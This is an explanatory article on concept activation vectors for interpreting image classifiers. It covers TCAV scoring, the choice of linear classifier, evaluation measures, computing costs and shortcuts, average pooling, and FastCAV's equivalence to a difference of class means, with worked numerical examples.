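# Fast methods for computing concept activation vectors, and how they compare with standard training

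## Concept activation vectors and the standard way to fit them

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents something a person can name, such as stripes, the colour red or a lab coat. Researchers use CAVs to explain trained networks. With a CAV for stripes, they can check whether an image classifier represents stripes, and whether its output for "zebra" goes up when the internal signal for stripes gets stronger. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a scoring method that uses them, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Saliency maps, a popular way to explain image networks at the time, highlight the pixels that mattered for one picture, while TCAV gives one number for a whole class of pictures. Analysts can choose their own concept by supplying example images, and they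 don't need to retrain the network.

### Layers, activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, whose entries are the layer's activations for that input. For an image, a layer's output is often a grid with a width, a height and a number of channels, which the TCAV procedure flattens into one list. If the list has *d* entries, each input becomes a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. This *d* can be large. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) gives values of 100,352 for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, an image classifier from 2016 (7 × 7 positions times 2,048 channels), and 1,049,600 for the last layer of the newer EVA-02-L/14.

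A single entry of the list is often a poor match for a concept, since it can respond to several unrelated things. CAVs rest on the assumption that a concept may instead correspond to a direction, a fixed weighted mixture of entries along which the activations move as the concept becomes more present. Kim and colleagues supported this assumption with earlier work in which simple linear classifiers picked out meaningful properties in the middle layers of networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite later experiments on synthetic data, where networks with more features than dimensions to store them in placed the features along nearly perpendicular directions. However, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that some concepts do not separate along any straight direction, and that other researchers have proposed curved regions of activation space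 for those cases.

### From example images to a vector

The analyst first collects a concept set, for instance photographs of striped objects. This set can be small and need not come from the network's training data. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst also collects a random set for contrast, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. Here *f(x)* denotes the activations of input *x* at that layer, and *n* is the total number of examples in the two sets.

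Next comes a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset,

$$g(a) = w \cdot a + b,$$

and training adjusts *w* and *b* until *g* is positive for concept examples and negative for random ones, as far as possible. The points where *g* equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if *d* is 2 and a hyperplane if *d* is larger. The weight vector *w* stands at a right angle to this boundary and points to the concept side. Dividing it by its length gives the CAV, $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$. Kim and colleagues also use a variant, the relative CAV, in which other concepts take the place of the random set (striped against dotted and meshed, say), so that the vector captures what distinguishes one texture from its relatives.

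The classifier will produce a direction even if the concept set is an arbitrary collection of images, so the vector may not mean anything. When *d* is at least *n* − 1 and the points are in general position, a flat boundary can separate them perfectly under any labelling. A perfect fit to 120 training images in 100,352 dimensions is therefore no evidence of a concept, so the analyst measures accuracy on held-out examples. Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set and treated the resulting accuracy as a rough lower bound on how well each layer represents a concept. Colours separated well in every layer, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects, rose in the higher layers.

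### From a vector to a score

A network can represent stripes without its zebra output depending on them. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats the classifier's accuracy as evidence about whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivity as evidence about whether the network's prediction uses it.

Let $h_k(a)$ be the network's raw output for class *k* (its logit) as a function of the activations at the chosen layer. The sensitivity of class *k* to the concept, for one input *x*, is the rate at which this output changes when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV:

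$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the logit changes with each activation, and the dot product with *v* combines these rates into the rate of change along the concept's direction. A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for this picture. The gradient does not depend on *v*, so the analyst can compute it once per picture and reuse it for any number of CAVs at the same layer.

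To get from single pictures to a class, Kim and colleagues count signs. With $X_k$ as the set of inputs of class *k*, the TCAV score is

$$T = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score near 1 means that the concept raises the class output for almost every picture, a score near 0 means that it almost never does, and a score around 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a picture whose zebra logit barely rises counts as much as one whose logit rises sharply. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use magnitudes instead. Captum, an open-source interpretability library from Meta, reports both the sign count and a magnitude version, which divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of all absolute sensitivities.

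Both *v* and *T* depend on which random images the analyst happened to draw. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole fit with many different random sets, typically 500, and ask whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value they take as their null hypothesis. If the *s* runs give scores with mean $\bar T$ and standard deviation $\sigma_T$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{\sigma_T / \sqrt{s}}.$$

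They use a two-sided t-test with a Bonferroni correction that halves the usual p-value threshold, and they discard concepts that fail. In their own experiments, the "dotted" concept got a high score for zebras in one layer of the image network GoogleNet, but failed the test. However, a concept can pass and still be of little practical interest. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean score of only 0.53 gives a *t* of about 3.4, which is highly significant.

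Kim and colleagues also tested the method where they roughly knew the right answer. They built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions with different probabilities of a wrong caption. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each relied on the image or the caption. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. For cabs, the image concept scored high in all four networks, and for cucumbers its score rose as the captions became less reliable. This small experiment checks which of two concepts matters more to a network, but not whether either CAV points in exactly the right direction.

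### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, a layer might have only two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, where stripes raise $a_1$ by 2 and leave $a_2$ unchanged. Brightness is unrelated to stripes but raises both activations by the same amount. Three striped pictures, from dark to bright, have activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3). Three random pictures, in the same order, have activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3).

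A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Here the solution is *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = −1, which gives +1 for every striped picture and −1 for every random one. Scaling *w* to unit length gives the CAV, (0.71, −0.71).

This vector lies 45 degrees away from (1, 0), the direction in which stripes move the activations. The two directions differ because subtracting $a_2$ from $a_1$ cancels the variation in brightness, which makes the two sets easier to separate. The literature calls such variation a distractor, meaning that it is unrelated to the concept but a classifier can separate the sets better by accounting for it.

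To calculate the score, suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as $h(a) = 2a_1 + a_2^2/2$. Its gradient is $(2, a_2)$, so the sensitivity along the CAV is $(2 - a_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Four zebra pictures of different brightness give the following values.

| Zebra picture | Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark | (2.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 1.06 |
| Dark | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.71 |
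| Medium | (3.5, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | 0.35 |
| Very bright | (6, 4) | (2, 4) | −1.41 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The magnitude version is 0.60, because the one negative value is large. Along the true stripe direction (1, 0), every picture would have a sensitivity of 2 and the score would be 1.

If a second random set happens to contain only dark pictures, at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), the widest gap runs between (1, 1) and (3, 1). The boundary is then the vertical line $a_1 = 2$, and the CAV is (1, 0). This unrepresentative sample has produced the correct direction by luck, and the TCAV score is 1. Over the two runs, the mean score is 0.875 and the standard error is 0.125, which gives *t* = 3. With only two runs, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20, so the test cannot rule out chance even though both scores are well above 0.5.

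### Which classifiers count as standard

Kim and colleagues specify only "a binary linear classifier", so what counts as standard comes down to the code that people run. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV code defaults to a linear SVM, trained by stochastic gradient descent. The training minimises the hinge loss

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y\,(w \cdot a + b)),$$

averaged over the examples, plus a penalty on the length of *w*, where *y* is +1 for concept examples and −1 for random ones. It visits the examples one at a time and adjusts *w* and *b* a little after each. An example that already sits far enough on the correct side has zero loss and no further pull on the boundary.

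Logistic regression is the main alternative. Its loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot a + b)})$, never reaches zero, so every example has some influence on the result. Wenkmann and Garreau use it for their main analysis, partly because it is easier to analyze mathematically, and the official TCAV code includes it as an option. Captum also offers logistic regression, but its default for CAVs is scikit-learn's stochastic gradient classifier with the standard hinge loss. Xplique, a library for TensorFlow models, has the same default and accepts any other scikit-learn model. The research code in DetoxAI also defaults to a linear SVM, with ridge regression among the alternatives. A linear SVM is therefore the sensible baseline for a faster method, and Schmalwasser and colleagues call its vector the SVM-CAV.

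Results can vary even with the shared default. A solver that visits examples in random order can return slightly different vectors from identical data, and the user can choose the strength of the penalty. The share of examples held out for testing also differs. Out of 120 examples, the original paper's ratio holds out 30, Captum's default 39 and Xplique's default 24. With 24 test examples, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, so small differences between methods on a single concept mean very little.

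### Four measures for comparing methods

Replacing the classifier fit with a faster computation produces a different vector. Whether the new vector is good enough depends on what the analyst needs from it, and four measures cover most of those needs.

Held-out accuracy is the share of new examples that land on the correct side of the boundary. For *m* examples that played no part in computing the vector,

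$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i\,(v \cdot f(x_i) + b) > 0\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the offset that goes with the unit vector. Chance level is 0.5 for sets of equal size. With unequal sets the figure can mislead, as Schnoor and colleagues warn: given 60 concept images and 600 random ones, a classifier that always answers "random" is right 91% of the time. Accuracy also depends on *b*, which plays no role in the sensitivity or the TCAV score. Two methods can return the same vector with different offsets, and then they differ in accuracy while every explanation that follows from them is identical.

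Agreement is the cosine similarity between the vectors that two methods, A and B, compute from the same examples:

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) = \frac{v_A \cdot v_B}{\lVert v_A \rVert\,\lVert v_B \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular. Their cosine has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.003 for *d* = 100,352, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance, but that does not make it a good result. Two vectors with low agreement can still be equally accurate, since many different directions separate a few dozen images in so large a space. High agreement with the SVM-CAV means only that the fast vector shares the baseline's qualities, including any errors.

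Faithfulness concerns the concept itself. Suppose that for each of *m* inputs there is a version $x_i^+$ with the concept and a version $x_i^-$ without it, alike in everything else. The average shift in activations between them gives a reference direction *u*, and faithfulness is the cosine between the CAV and this reference:

$$u = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(f(x_i^+) - f(x_i^-)\big), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \cos(v, u).$$

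In the worked example, *u* is (2, 0). The first SVM-CAV separates striped from random pictures perfectly at any brightness, and its faithfulness is 0.71. The vector (1, 0) has a faithfulness of 1, but no boundary perpendicular to it classifies more than five of the six original pictures correctly, because the dark striped picture and the bright random one both have $a_1 = 3$. Since the more accurate vector here is less faithful, a comparison that reports only accuracy could favour the wrong method for an analyst who cares about the direction.

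It is hard to find *u* with real photographs, because nobody can photograph the same zebra with and without its stripes. Measuring it directly requires synthetic or edited images, and much of the other evidence is indirect. For example, Kim and colleagues learned a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because executives wear suits and ties. Whether that counts as a failure of faithfulness depends on whether suits belong to the concept "CEO", which is a matter of judgment.

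Stability is about what happens when the analyst draws the examples again. Schmalwasser and colleagues keep the concept set fixed, draw 30 random sets, compute a CAV from each and average the cosine over all pairs. For *R* draws,

$$\text{stability} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

Wenkmann and Garreau instead sum the variances of the vector's individual entries across draws, which gives zero when the vector never changes. For vectors of unit length the two measures are equivalent, because the summed sample variance equals one minus the average pairwise cosine. For raw classifier weights they can differ, because a stronger penalty shortens *w* and so lowers the variance even if the directions scatter as widely as before. Both measures also depend on which examples are redrawn. Redrawing only the random set leaves out the variation that would come from choosing other striped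 photographs, so Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random.

Stability does not show that a method finds the right concept direction, since a method that returned the same vector for any set of examples would be perfectly stable. Wenkmann and Garreau say explicitly that their stability results do not settle which method performs best, a question they consider hard to answer without a known ground truth. A method can also match the concept direction on average and still miss it badly on most individual draws of examples. Close agreement between two methods does not show that either is stable, because their vectors can change in the same way from one draw to the next when both use the same examples. Even a stable vector does not guarantee a stable TCAV score, because an image's sensitivity can change sign after a tiny change in *v* if it is close to zero.

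## The cost of standard fitting, and cheaper classifiers

The standard procedure trains a separate classifier for every combination of concept, layer and random set, so computation time becomes a problem in larger studies. An analyst testing a single concept, such as stripes, in one layer has little need for a faster way to compute a CAV.

### Where the time goes

One forward pass per image produces the activations of all layers, so *C* concept sets and *R* random sets of *m* images each require *m*(*C* + *R*) forward passes, regardless of the number of layers. The analyst then fits a separate classifier for each combination of concept, random set and layer, which takes *C* × *R* × *L* fits for *L* layers. TCAV scores also require one gradient per class image and layer, but all CAVs at a layer can use the same gradients.

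The main comparison by Schmalwasser and colleagues used 48 concepts from the image collection Broden and 30 random sets, with 60 images in every set. Processing these 4,680 images would take 47 seconds at 100 images a second. Pairing each concept with each random set requires 1,440 fits per layer. At the pre-final layer of ResNet50, where *d* is 100,352, they report an average of 13.8 seconds per SVM-CAV on a server with 48 processor cores. Run one after another, the 1,440 fits would take about 5.5 hours. With the 500 random sets that Kim and colleagues typically used, the fitting would take 3.8 days.

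The 13.8 seconds may cover more than one fit, though. For the network RegNetY, Schmalwasser and colleagues list 312.4 seconds per SVM-CAV in one table and 5.207 in another, with the same accuracy and stability in both. The mean time and its standard deviation both differ by a factor of 60, perhaps because the second table divides the total for a batch to give a time per vector. If the same applies to ResNet50, the 5.5 hours would be 5.5 minutes. Ratios between methods within one table are therefore safer to use than the absolute times.

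The number of concepts affects computing time much less when all concepts share the same examples. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method that trains its concept models on one shared probe set using CLIP, which maps images and text into a common space. Going from 500 to 20,000 concepts added only 8 seconds to the total time, or about 0.4 milliseconds per extra concept. Enlarging the probe set increased the time much more.

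### What each solver does

A linear SVM has two equivalent formulations. Solving the primal problem gives the weight vector *w* directly, with *d* unknowns plus the offset. The dual problem has *n* unknowns, one weight per example. *Training a Support Vector Machine in the Primal* (Chapelle, 2006) pointed out that most of the literature concentrated on the dual, although the primal can also be solved efficiently. For either formulation, Schmalwasser and colleagues give a computational complexity of order max(*n*, *d*) · min(*n*, *d*)², which is *dn*² when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

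Sequential minimal optimization works on the dual. It repeatedly picks two examples and finds the best values for their weights while holding the others fixed, until no pair improves the fit. Each step needs the dot products of the chosen examples with all the others, and each dot product takes *d* multiplications. With 120 examples there are only 7,260 different dot products, including each example's with itself, so a program can keep them all in memory. Computing them takes on the order of *n*²*d* multiplications, and the steps after that no longer depend on *d*.

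LIBLINEAR, a library for linear classifiers, avoids computing dot products between examples. Its primal solver approximates the loss near the current *w* with a quadratic function, moves towards that function's minimum and repeats. Each move takes several passes over the data, and each pass takes time on the order of *nd*.

Each update in stochastic gradient descent takes on the order of *d* operations, so *T* passes over *n* examples take on the order of *Tnd*. With 120 examples, stochastic gradient descent does less arithmetic than an *n*²*d* method if it needs fewer than about 120 passes. The number of passes depends on the data and the stopping rule, so training times can be quite different for two concepts with the same *n* and *d*.

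Schmalwasser and colleagues timed these three implementations before choosing their baseline. They varied *n* with *d* fixed at 2, then *d* with *n* fixed at 50, and found that gradient descent was the fastest for their purpose. According to Xplique's documentation, its alternative to gradient descent, which uses the sequential method, takes longer.

Logistic regression has no closed-form solution either. The usual solvers compute the gradient over all examples, adjust *w* and repeat, and each round takes on the order of *nd* operations. Sparse logistic regression replaces the penalty on the length of *w* with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This sets many entries to exactly zero, so the CAV uses only some of the activations. The new penalty is not differentiable at zero, so it needs a different solver, but a pass over the data still takes on the order of *nd*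 operations.

Ridge regression treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers to predict. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of *w*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let *X* be the matrix with one row of activations per example, and *y* the list of labels. Leaving out the offset, the solution is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

The matrix in brackets is *d* × *d*. For 100,352 dimensions, it takes up about 80 gigabytes in double precision, and solving the system directly takes on the order of *d*³, or 10¹⁵, operations.

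Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the direction along which the two class averages lie far apart relative to the spread within each class. If $m_c$ and $m_r$ are the average activations of the concept set and the random set, and $S_w$ is the matrix that describes the spread within the sets, the direction is

$$w \propto S_w^{-1}(m_c - m_r).$$

LDA has the same problem as ridge regression in its textbook form. Treder (2018) writes in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* that the computation such methods need grows with the cube of the number of features, which can make repeated fitting intractable with even a few thousand features. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, $S_w$ has no inverse, so LDA needs a penalty or some other substitute. Treder also uses the fact that two-class LDA gives the same direction as least-squares regression on the labels, and regularised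 LDA gives the same direction as ridge regression. Any shortcut for ridge regression therefore also works for regularised LDA.

Searching for a good penalty can add more to training time than the choice of solver. DetoxAI's code tries ten penalty values for each CAV, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴. With scikit-learn's default of five-fold cross-validation and a final refit, this takes 51 fits per vector. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that logistic probes on language models also took longer with a tuned penalty than with a preset one.

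### Solving the problem through dot products

The weight vector has *d* entries, but the data restrict it to a much smaller space. Any *w* is the sum of a part that is a weighted mixture of the examples and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part changes none of the scores $w \cdot x_i$, where $x_i$ is the *i*-th row of *X*, so it cannot reduce the loss. It does make *w* longer. A fit that penalises the length therefore sets it to zero, and the solution has the form

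$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i = X^\top \alpha.$$

Only the *n* weights in α remain to be found. The scores on the training examples become *G*α and the squared length of *w* becomes $\alpha^\top G \alpha$, where $G = XX^\top$ is the *n*-by-*n* matrix of dot products between examples. Once the program has computed *G*, it can set the activations aside until it assembles the final vector. For ridge regression,

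$$\alpha = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} y.$$

For example, with one concept example (1, 2, 0, 2), one random example (1, 0, 2, 0) and λ = 1, the textbook formula needs a 4-by-4 matrix. The small system needs only the dot products, which are 9 for the concept example with itself, 5 for the random example with itself, and 1 between the two. Adding λ to the first two gives a matrix with rows (10, 1) and (1, 6). With the right-hand side (1, −1), the solution is α = (7/59, −11/59). Adding up the examples with these weights gives *w* = (−4, 14, −22, 14)/59, the same vector the larger system gives. With real activations, a 120-by-120 system replaces one with 100,352 rows and columns.

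The argument also covers SVMs and ordinary logistic regression, which then need an iterative solver for 120 unknowns. It does not cover sparse logistic regression, which penalizes the sum of the absolute entries of *w*, because that sum depends on the individual axes as well as on the length of *w*. A program can handle the offset by using *G* alone to subtract the average activation. The shortcut gives the same vector apart from rounding, whereas switching from an SVM to ridge regression changes it.

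Parts of *G* can also be reused between fits. With 60 concept images and 60 random ones, *G* contains the dot products among the concept images, among the random images, and between the two groups. The analyst can keep the products among concept images when drawing a new random set, and those among random images when moving to another concept with the same random sets. Only the products between the two groups are new for every pair of sets.

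For 48 concepts and 30 separate random sets, computing each block once takes 5.3 million dot products, about half as many as computing them afresh for every fit. Each dot product takes 100,352 multiplications, so a processor core that does ten billion a second would finish in just under a minute. Solving the 1,440 small ridge systems and assembling the vectors should add only a few seconds. The saving grows if the random sets overlap. When all of them come from a pool of 1,000 images, 3.5 million dot products are enough for any number of sets, so computing *G* would take no longer for 500 random sets than for 30.

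The published SVM baseline used no part of this shortcut. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran gradient descent on the full activations, which they say "completely relearns" the classifier for each random set. DetoxAI also passes the full activations to every fit. The ridge baseline of Schmalwasser and colleagues probably used the first half of the shortcut, since it came from scikit-learn, whose default ridge solver for ordinary dense data switches to the *n*-by-*n* matrix when there are more features than examples. It would still have rebuilt the matrix for each fit. The published speed-ups over SVM-CAV are therefore relative to the usual software, and a more carefully engineered baseline would narrow the gap.

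The small matrix helps with validation too. Treder used it to get cross-validated predictions without training a new classifier for each fold. For ridge regression without an offset, the matrix $H = G(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ turns the true labels into the fitted values. Let $\hat e$ be the errors that the classifier trained on all the data makes on one fold, and $H_{\text{fold}}$ the part of *H* that belongs to this fold. The errors that the fold would have had if training had left it out are

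$$\dot e = (I - H_{\text{fold}})^{-1} \hat e.$$

*H* does not depend on the labels, so the analyst can also reuse it when shuffling them thousands of times for a significance test. Treder reports speed-ups of up to 10,000 times over retraining on every fold, depending on the ratio of features to examples. Treder used brain recordings, and no CAV comparison appears to have adopted the method. It would suit a penalty search like DetoxAI's, where most of the 51 fits serve only to estimate accuracy on the folds.

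### Measured times for trained classifiers

Schmalwasser and colleagues reran their experiment on a smaller scale with more kinds of classifier, again on CPUs only. The table gives their average times in seconds. It leaves out RegNetY, whose SVM entry seems to come from a single layer, while the other classifiers' entries seem to be averages over several.

| Network | Average *d* | SVM | Ridge | Logistic | LDA |
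|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 140,560 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 6.52 | 3.42 |
| Inception-v3 | 206,169 | 1.37 | 0.41 | 8.68 | 10.76 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 281,925 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 7.09 | 8.87 |
| ResNet50 | 341,197 | 2.91 | 0.31 | 8.38 | 7.83 |
| EVA-G/14 | 696,298 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 8.50 | 19.14 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 753,830 | 1.17 | 0.70 | 9.36 | 16.84 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 899,653 | 1.52 | 0.92 | 7.66 | 23.47 |

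Ridge regression was the fastest trained classifier on every network. It was about 1.6 times as fast as the SVM on four of the seven networks and about 9 times as fast on ResNet50. Its accuracy was close to the SVM's or better, so it is a reasonable first choice for an analyst who wants to keep a trained classifier. FastCAV, which doesn't train a classifier, was even faster.

Logistic regression took between 3 and 16 times as long as the SVM, and LDA took between 3 and 19 times as long. Sparse logistic regression's times were within about 2% of those for ordinary logistic regression. In a separate test on chest X-rays with a DenseNet-121 network, the sparse version averaged 6.37 seconds and the SVM 0.44. The sparse version took between 12 and 18 times as long as the SVM for each of the 16 medical concepts listed individually.

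These times reflect the software as much as the classifiers. From ViT-B/16 to EVA-02-L/14, the average *d* and the time for ridge regression both grow by a factor of 6.4, and the time for LDA grows by 6.9. If the time for LDA were cubic in *d*, it would have grown by a factor of about 260, so the LDA baseline evidently avoided inverting a *d*-by-*d* matrix and was slow for some other reason. Regularised LDA and ridge regression give the same direction, so the baseline's times don't show that discriminant analysis is inherently slow. Logistic regression took only 18% longer on the larger network, so much of its time probably went into something other than arithmetic on the activations. The SVM took more than twice as long for ResNet50 as for ConvNeXt-XXL, even though ConvNeXt-XXL has over twice as many dimensions, perhaps because gradient descent needed more passes on ResNet50, where the concepts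 were also harder to separate.

### Pooling over image positions

The analyst can also shrink *d* before fitting. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, averaging each channel over its 49 positions leaves 2,048 numbers per image. A solver whose running time per pass is proportional to *d* then completes each pass 49 times faster, which would cut the 5.5 hours in the earlier example to about 7 minutes if the number of passes stayed the same. Storage shrinks by the same factor, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, mentions several successors of TCAV that adopted average pooling to reduce memory use. In a vision transformer, the positions are image patches. ViT-B/16 has 197 positions, including one extra summary position, with 768 activations each, so averaging reduces 151,296 dimensions to 768.

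Averaging discards where in the image a channel responded and how concentrated the response was. On a 2 × 2 grid, channels with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both average 1. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) describes a method for finding concepts in activations that can also keep each channel's standard deviation. This distinguishes the two channels (1.73 against 0) and only doubles the number of values kept. However, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 4 still have the same mean and standard deviation.

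For many concepts this loss is harmless or even useful. *Neural Activation Patterns* treats position as a confounding factor, because an animal is the same animal at the top or bottom of a picture. If most of the striped photographs happen to show their object in the centre, a classifier on the full grid can separate the sets by the object's position, and pooling makes this harder. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed global average pooling for image classifiers, similarly argued that summing over positions makes the network more robust to shifts of the input.

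Pooling is a poor choice if the concept involves position, such as "sky above" or a shadow in one part of a lung. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that CAVs can depend on where in the image a concept appears, and it introduces a way to detect this dependence within a network. A pooled vector gives every position the same weight, so it cannot represent the dependence, and the test would not detect any. Pooling also tends to lose more information on larger grids. *Wise-SrNet* (2021), which proposes a replacement for average pooling in classifiers, notes that pooling merges 256 values per channel on a 16 × 16 grid, compared with 49 on a 7 × 7 grid. Early layers have the largest grids, so pooling removes the most information in the same layers where it saves the most time.

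A pooled vector can still help locate a concept in an image. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses a pooled vector with one entry per channel to produce a map of where the network recognised the concept. To compute sensitivities in the original activation space, the analyst copies each channel's entry to every position and takes the dot product with the gradient as before.

How much pooling affects the final explanation depends on whether later layers use position. ResNet50 averages over positions straight after its last convolutional layer, so its class outputs depend only on the 2,048 channel averages. Pooling that layer's activations before the fit therefore removes nothing the network uses later, although without pooling, position can still affect the direction a classifier finds. At earlier layers, the remaining convolutions use position, so a pooled CAV can miss something that affects the output.

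## Computing the vector from averages

Every classifier described so far searches for the weights that best separate the concept set from the random set. A method that needs much less computation instead averages the activations of each set and takes the direction from the random average to the concept average. FastCAV, which Schmalwasser and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, works this way. Two older methods do too, although their formulas look different.

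### The FastCAV algorithm

Let $n_c$ and $n_r$ be the numbers of concept and random examples, and $m_c$ and $m_r$ the average activations of the two sets at one layer. FastCAV has four steps:

1. Average the activations of all $n_c + n_r$ examples. This gives the global mean $\mu$.
2. Subtract $\mu$ from the activations of every concept example and average the results, which gives $m_c - \mu$.
3. Divide this vector by its length to get the CAV, *v*.
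4. Set the offset to $b = -v \cdot \mu$, so that the boundary passes through the global mean.

Computing the vector from averages requires no penalty strength or stopping rule. It also involves no randomness, so the same examples always give the same vector.

In the two-dimensional example, the striped pictures are at (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), and the random ones are at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The concept average is (4, 2) and the global mean is (3, 2), so the centred concept mean is (1, 0), which already has length 1. Stripes move the activations in this direction, whereas the SVM found (0.71, −0.71). The boundary is the vertical line $a_1 = 3$. Four of the six pictures fall on the correct side, and the dark striped picture and the bright random one lie on the line.

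Schmalwasser and colleagues say the method takes on the order of *nd* operations, with very small constants. For *n* = 120 examples and *d* = 100,352 dimensions, that is about 12 million additions. Stochastic gradient descent processes the same numbers many times, with more computation on each pass.

Averages are also easy to reuse. With 48 concepts and 30 random sets of 60 images each, a program that recomputes both averages for each of the 1,440 vectors needs about 17 billion additions. If it computes the 78 set averages once and stores them, each vector takes only a subtraction and a rescaling, and the total falls to about a billion operations.

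The method also needs little memory, because a program can add each image's activations to a running total and then discard them. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, the activations of all 4,680 images take up 1.9 gigabytes in single precision, and the 78 running totals take up 31 megabytes. For the last layer of EVA-02-L/14, the activations take up 19.6 gigabytes and the totals 330 megabytes. A solver that makes many passes has to store the activations, or at least the dot products between them. FastCAV needs individual activations again only for the held-out examples used to measure accuracy.

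### One direction under several names

Although step 2 uses the global mean, the resulting direction is simply the difference between the two set averages. The global mean is

$$\mu = \frac{n_c m_c + n_r m_r}{n_c + n_r},$$

and subtracting it from the concept average gives

$$m_c - \mu = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r}\,(m_c - m_r).$$

The fraction in front is positive, so it changes only the vector's length, and step 3 removes the fraction. This holds for sets of any size. For example, if the random set contains each of its three pictures three times, the global mean moves to (2.5, 2). The centred concept mean becomes (1.5, 0), which is 9/12 of (2, 0), so the CAV is still (1, 0).

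The set sizes do affect the boundary, which crosses the line between the two averages at a fraction $n_c/(n_c + n_r)$ of the way from the random average to the concept average. This is the midpoint when the sets are equal in size, but only one eleventh of the way with 60 concept images and 600 random ones. If the scores along *v* follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each set, and their averages are 2 apart, 43% of random images then land on the concept side, compared with 16% for a boundary at the midpoint. An analyst who reports accuracy for unequal sets should therefore use the midpoint or choose the offset separately.

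The pattern-based CAV of Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, starts from the opposite prediction problem. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues predict the activations from the label, with a separate one-variable regression for each activation. The slopes of these regressions make up the vector:

$$v \propto \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)},$$

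where *a* is the list of activations and *t* is the label. If *t* is 1 for concept examples and 0 for random ones, and *p* is the share of concept examples, then

$$\operatorname{cov}(a, t) = p\,m_c - p\,\mu = p\,(m_c - \mu) = p(1-p)(m_c - m_r), \qquad \operatorname{var}(t) = p(1-p).$$

Dividing the covariance by the label variance leaves $m_c - m_r$. The covariance is also *p* times FastCAV's centred concept mean, so the two methods compute nearly the same intermediate quantity. With labels +1 and −1, the final vector is half as long and has the same direction.

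The idea is older than both methods. Pahde and colleagues take the regression from Haufe and colleagues (2014), who studied how to interpret linear models of brain recordings. Wenkmann and Garreau credit the plain difference of means for CAVs to Martin (2019), and note that Visual-TCAV uses it. In the α-TCAV paper, Schnoor and colleagues credit the pattern-based CAV to both Martin and Weller (2019) and Pahde and colleagues. Pahde and colleagues had already mentioned that their vector takes less computation than a classifier's because it needs no parameter tuning. FastCAV adds a broad set of timings and an argument about its relation to the SVM.

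Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that FastCAV is a rescaled pattern-based CAV, and give the scaling factor for sets of equal and unequal size. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for changing image representations along concept directions, still lists DiffMean, FastCAV and the pattern-based CAV as three separate methods. *E-TCAV* (2026) also treats FastCAV as an alternative to the covariance formula, but prefers the formula because it is invariant to feature scaling and more robust to noise. FastCAV shares these properties, since it has the same direction for binary labels. Similar results from the three methods therefore don't independently confirm each other, and the speed measurements for FastCAV should carry over to any sensible implementation of the other two.

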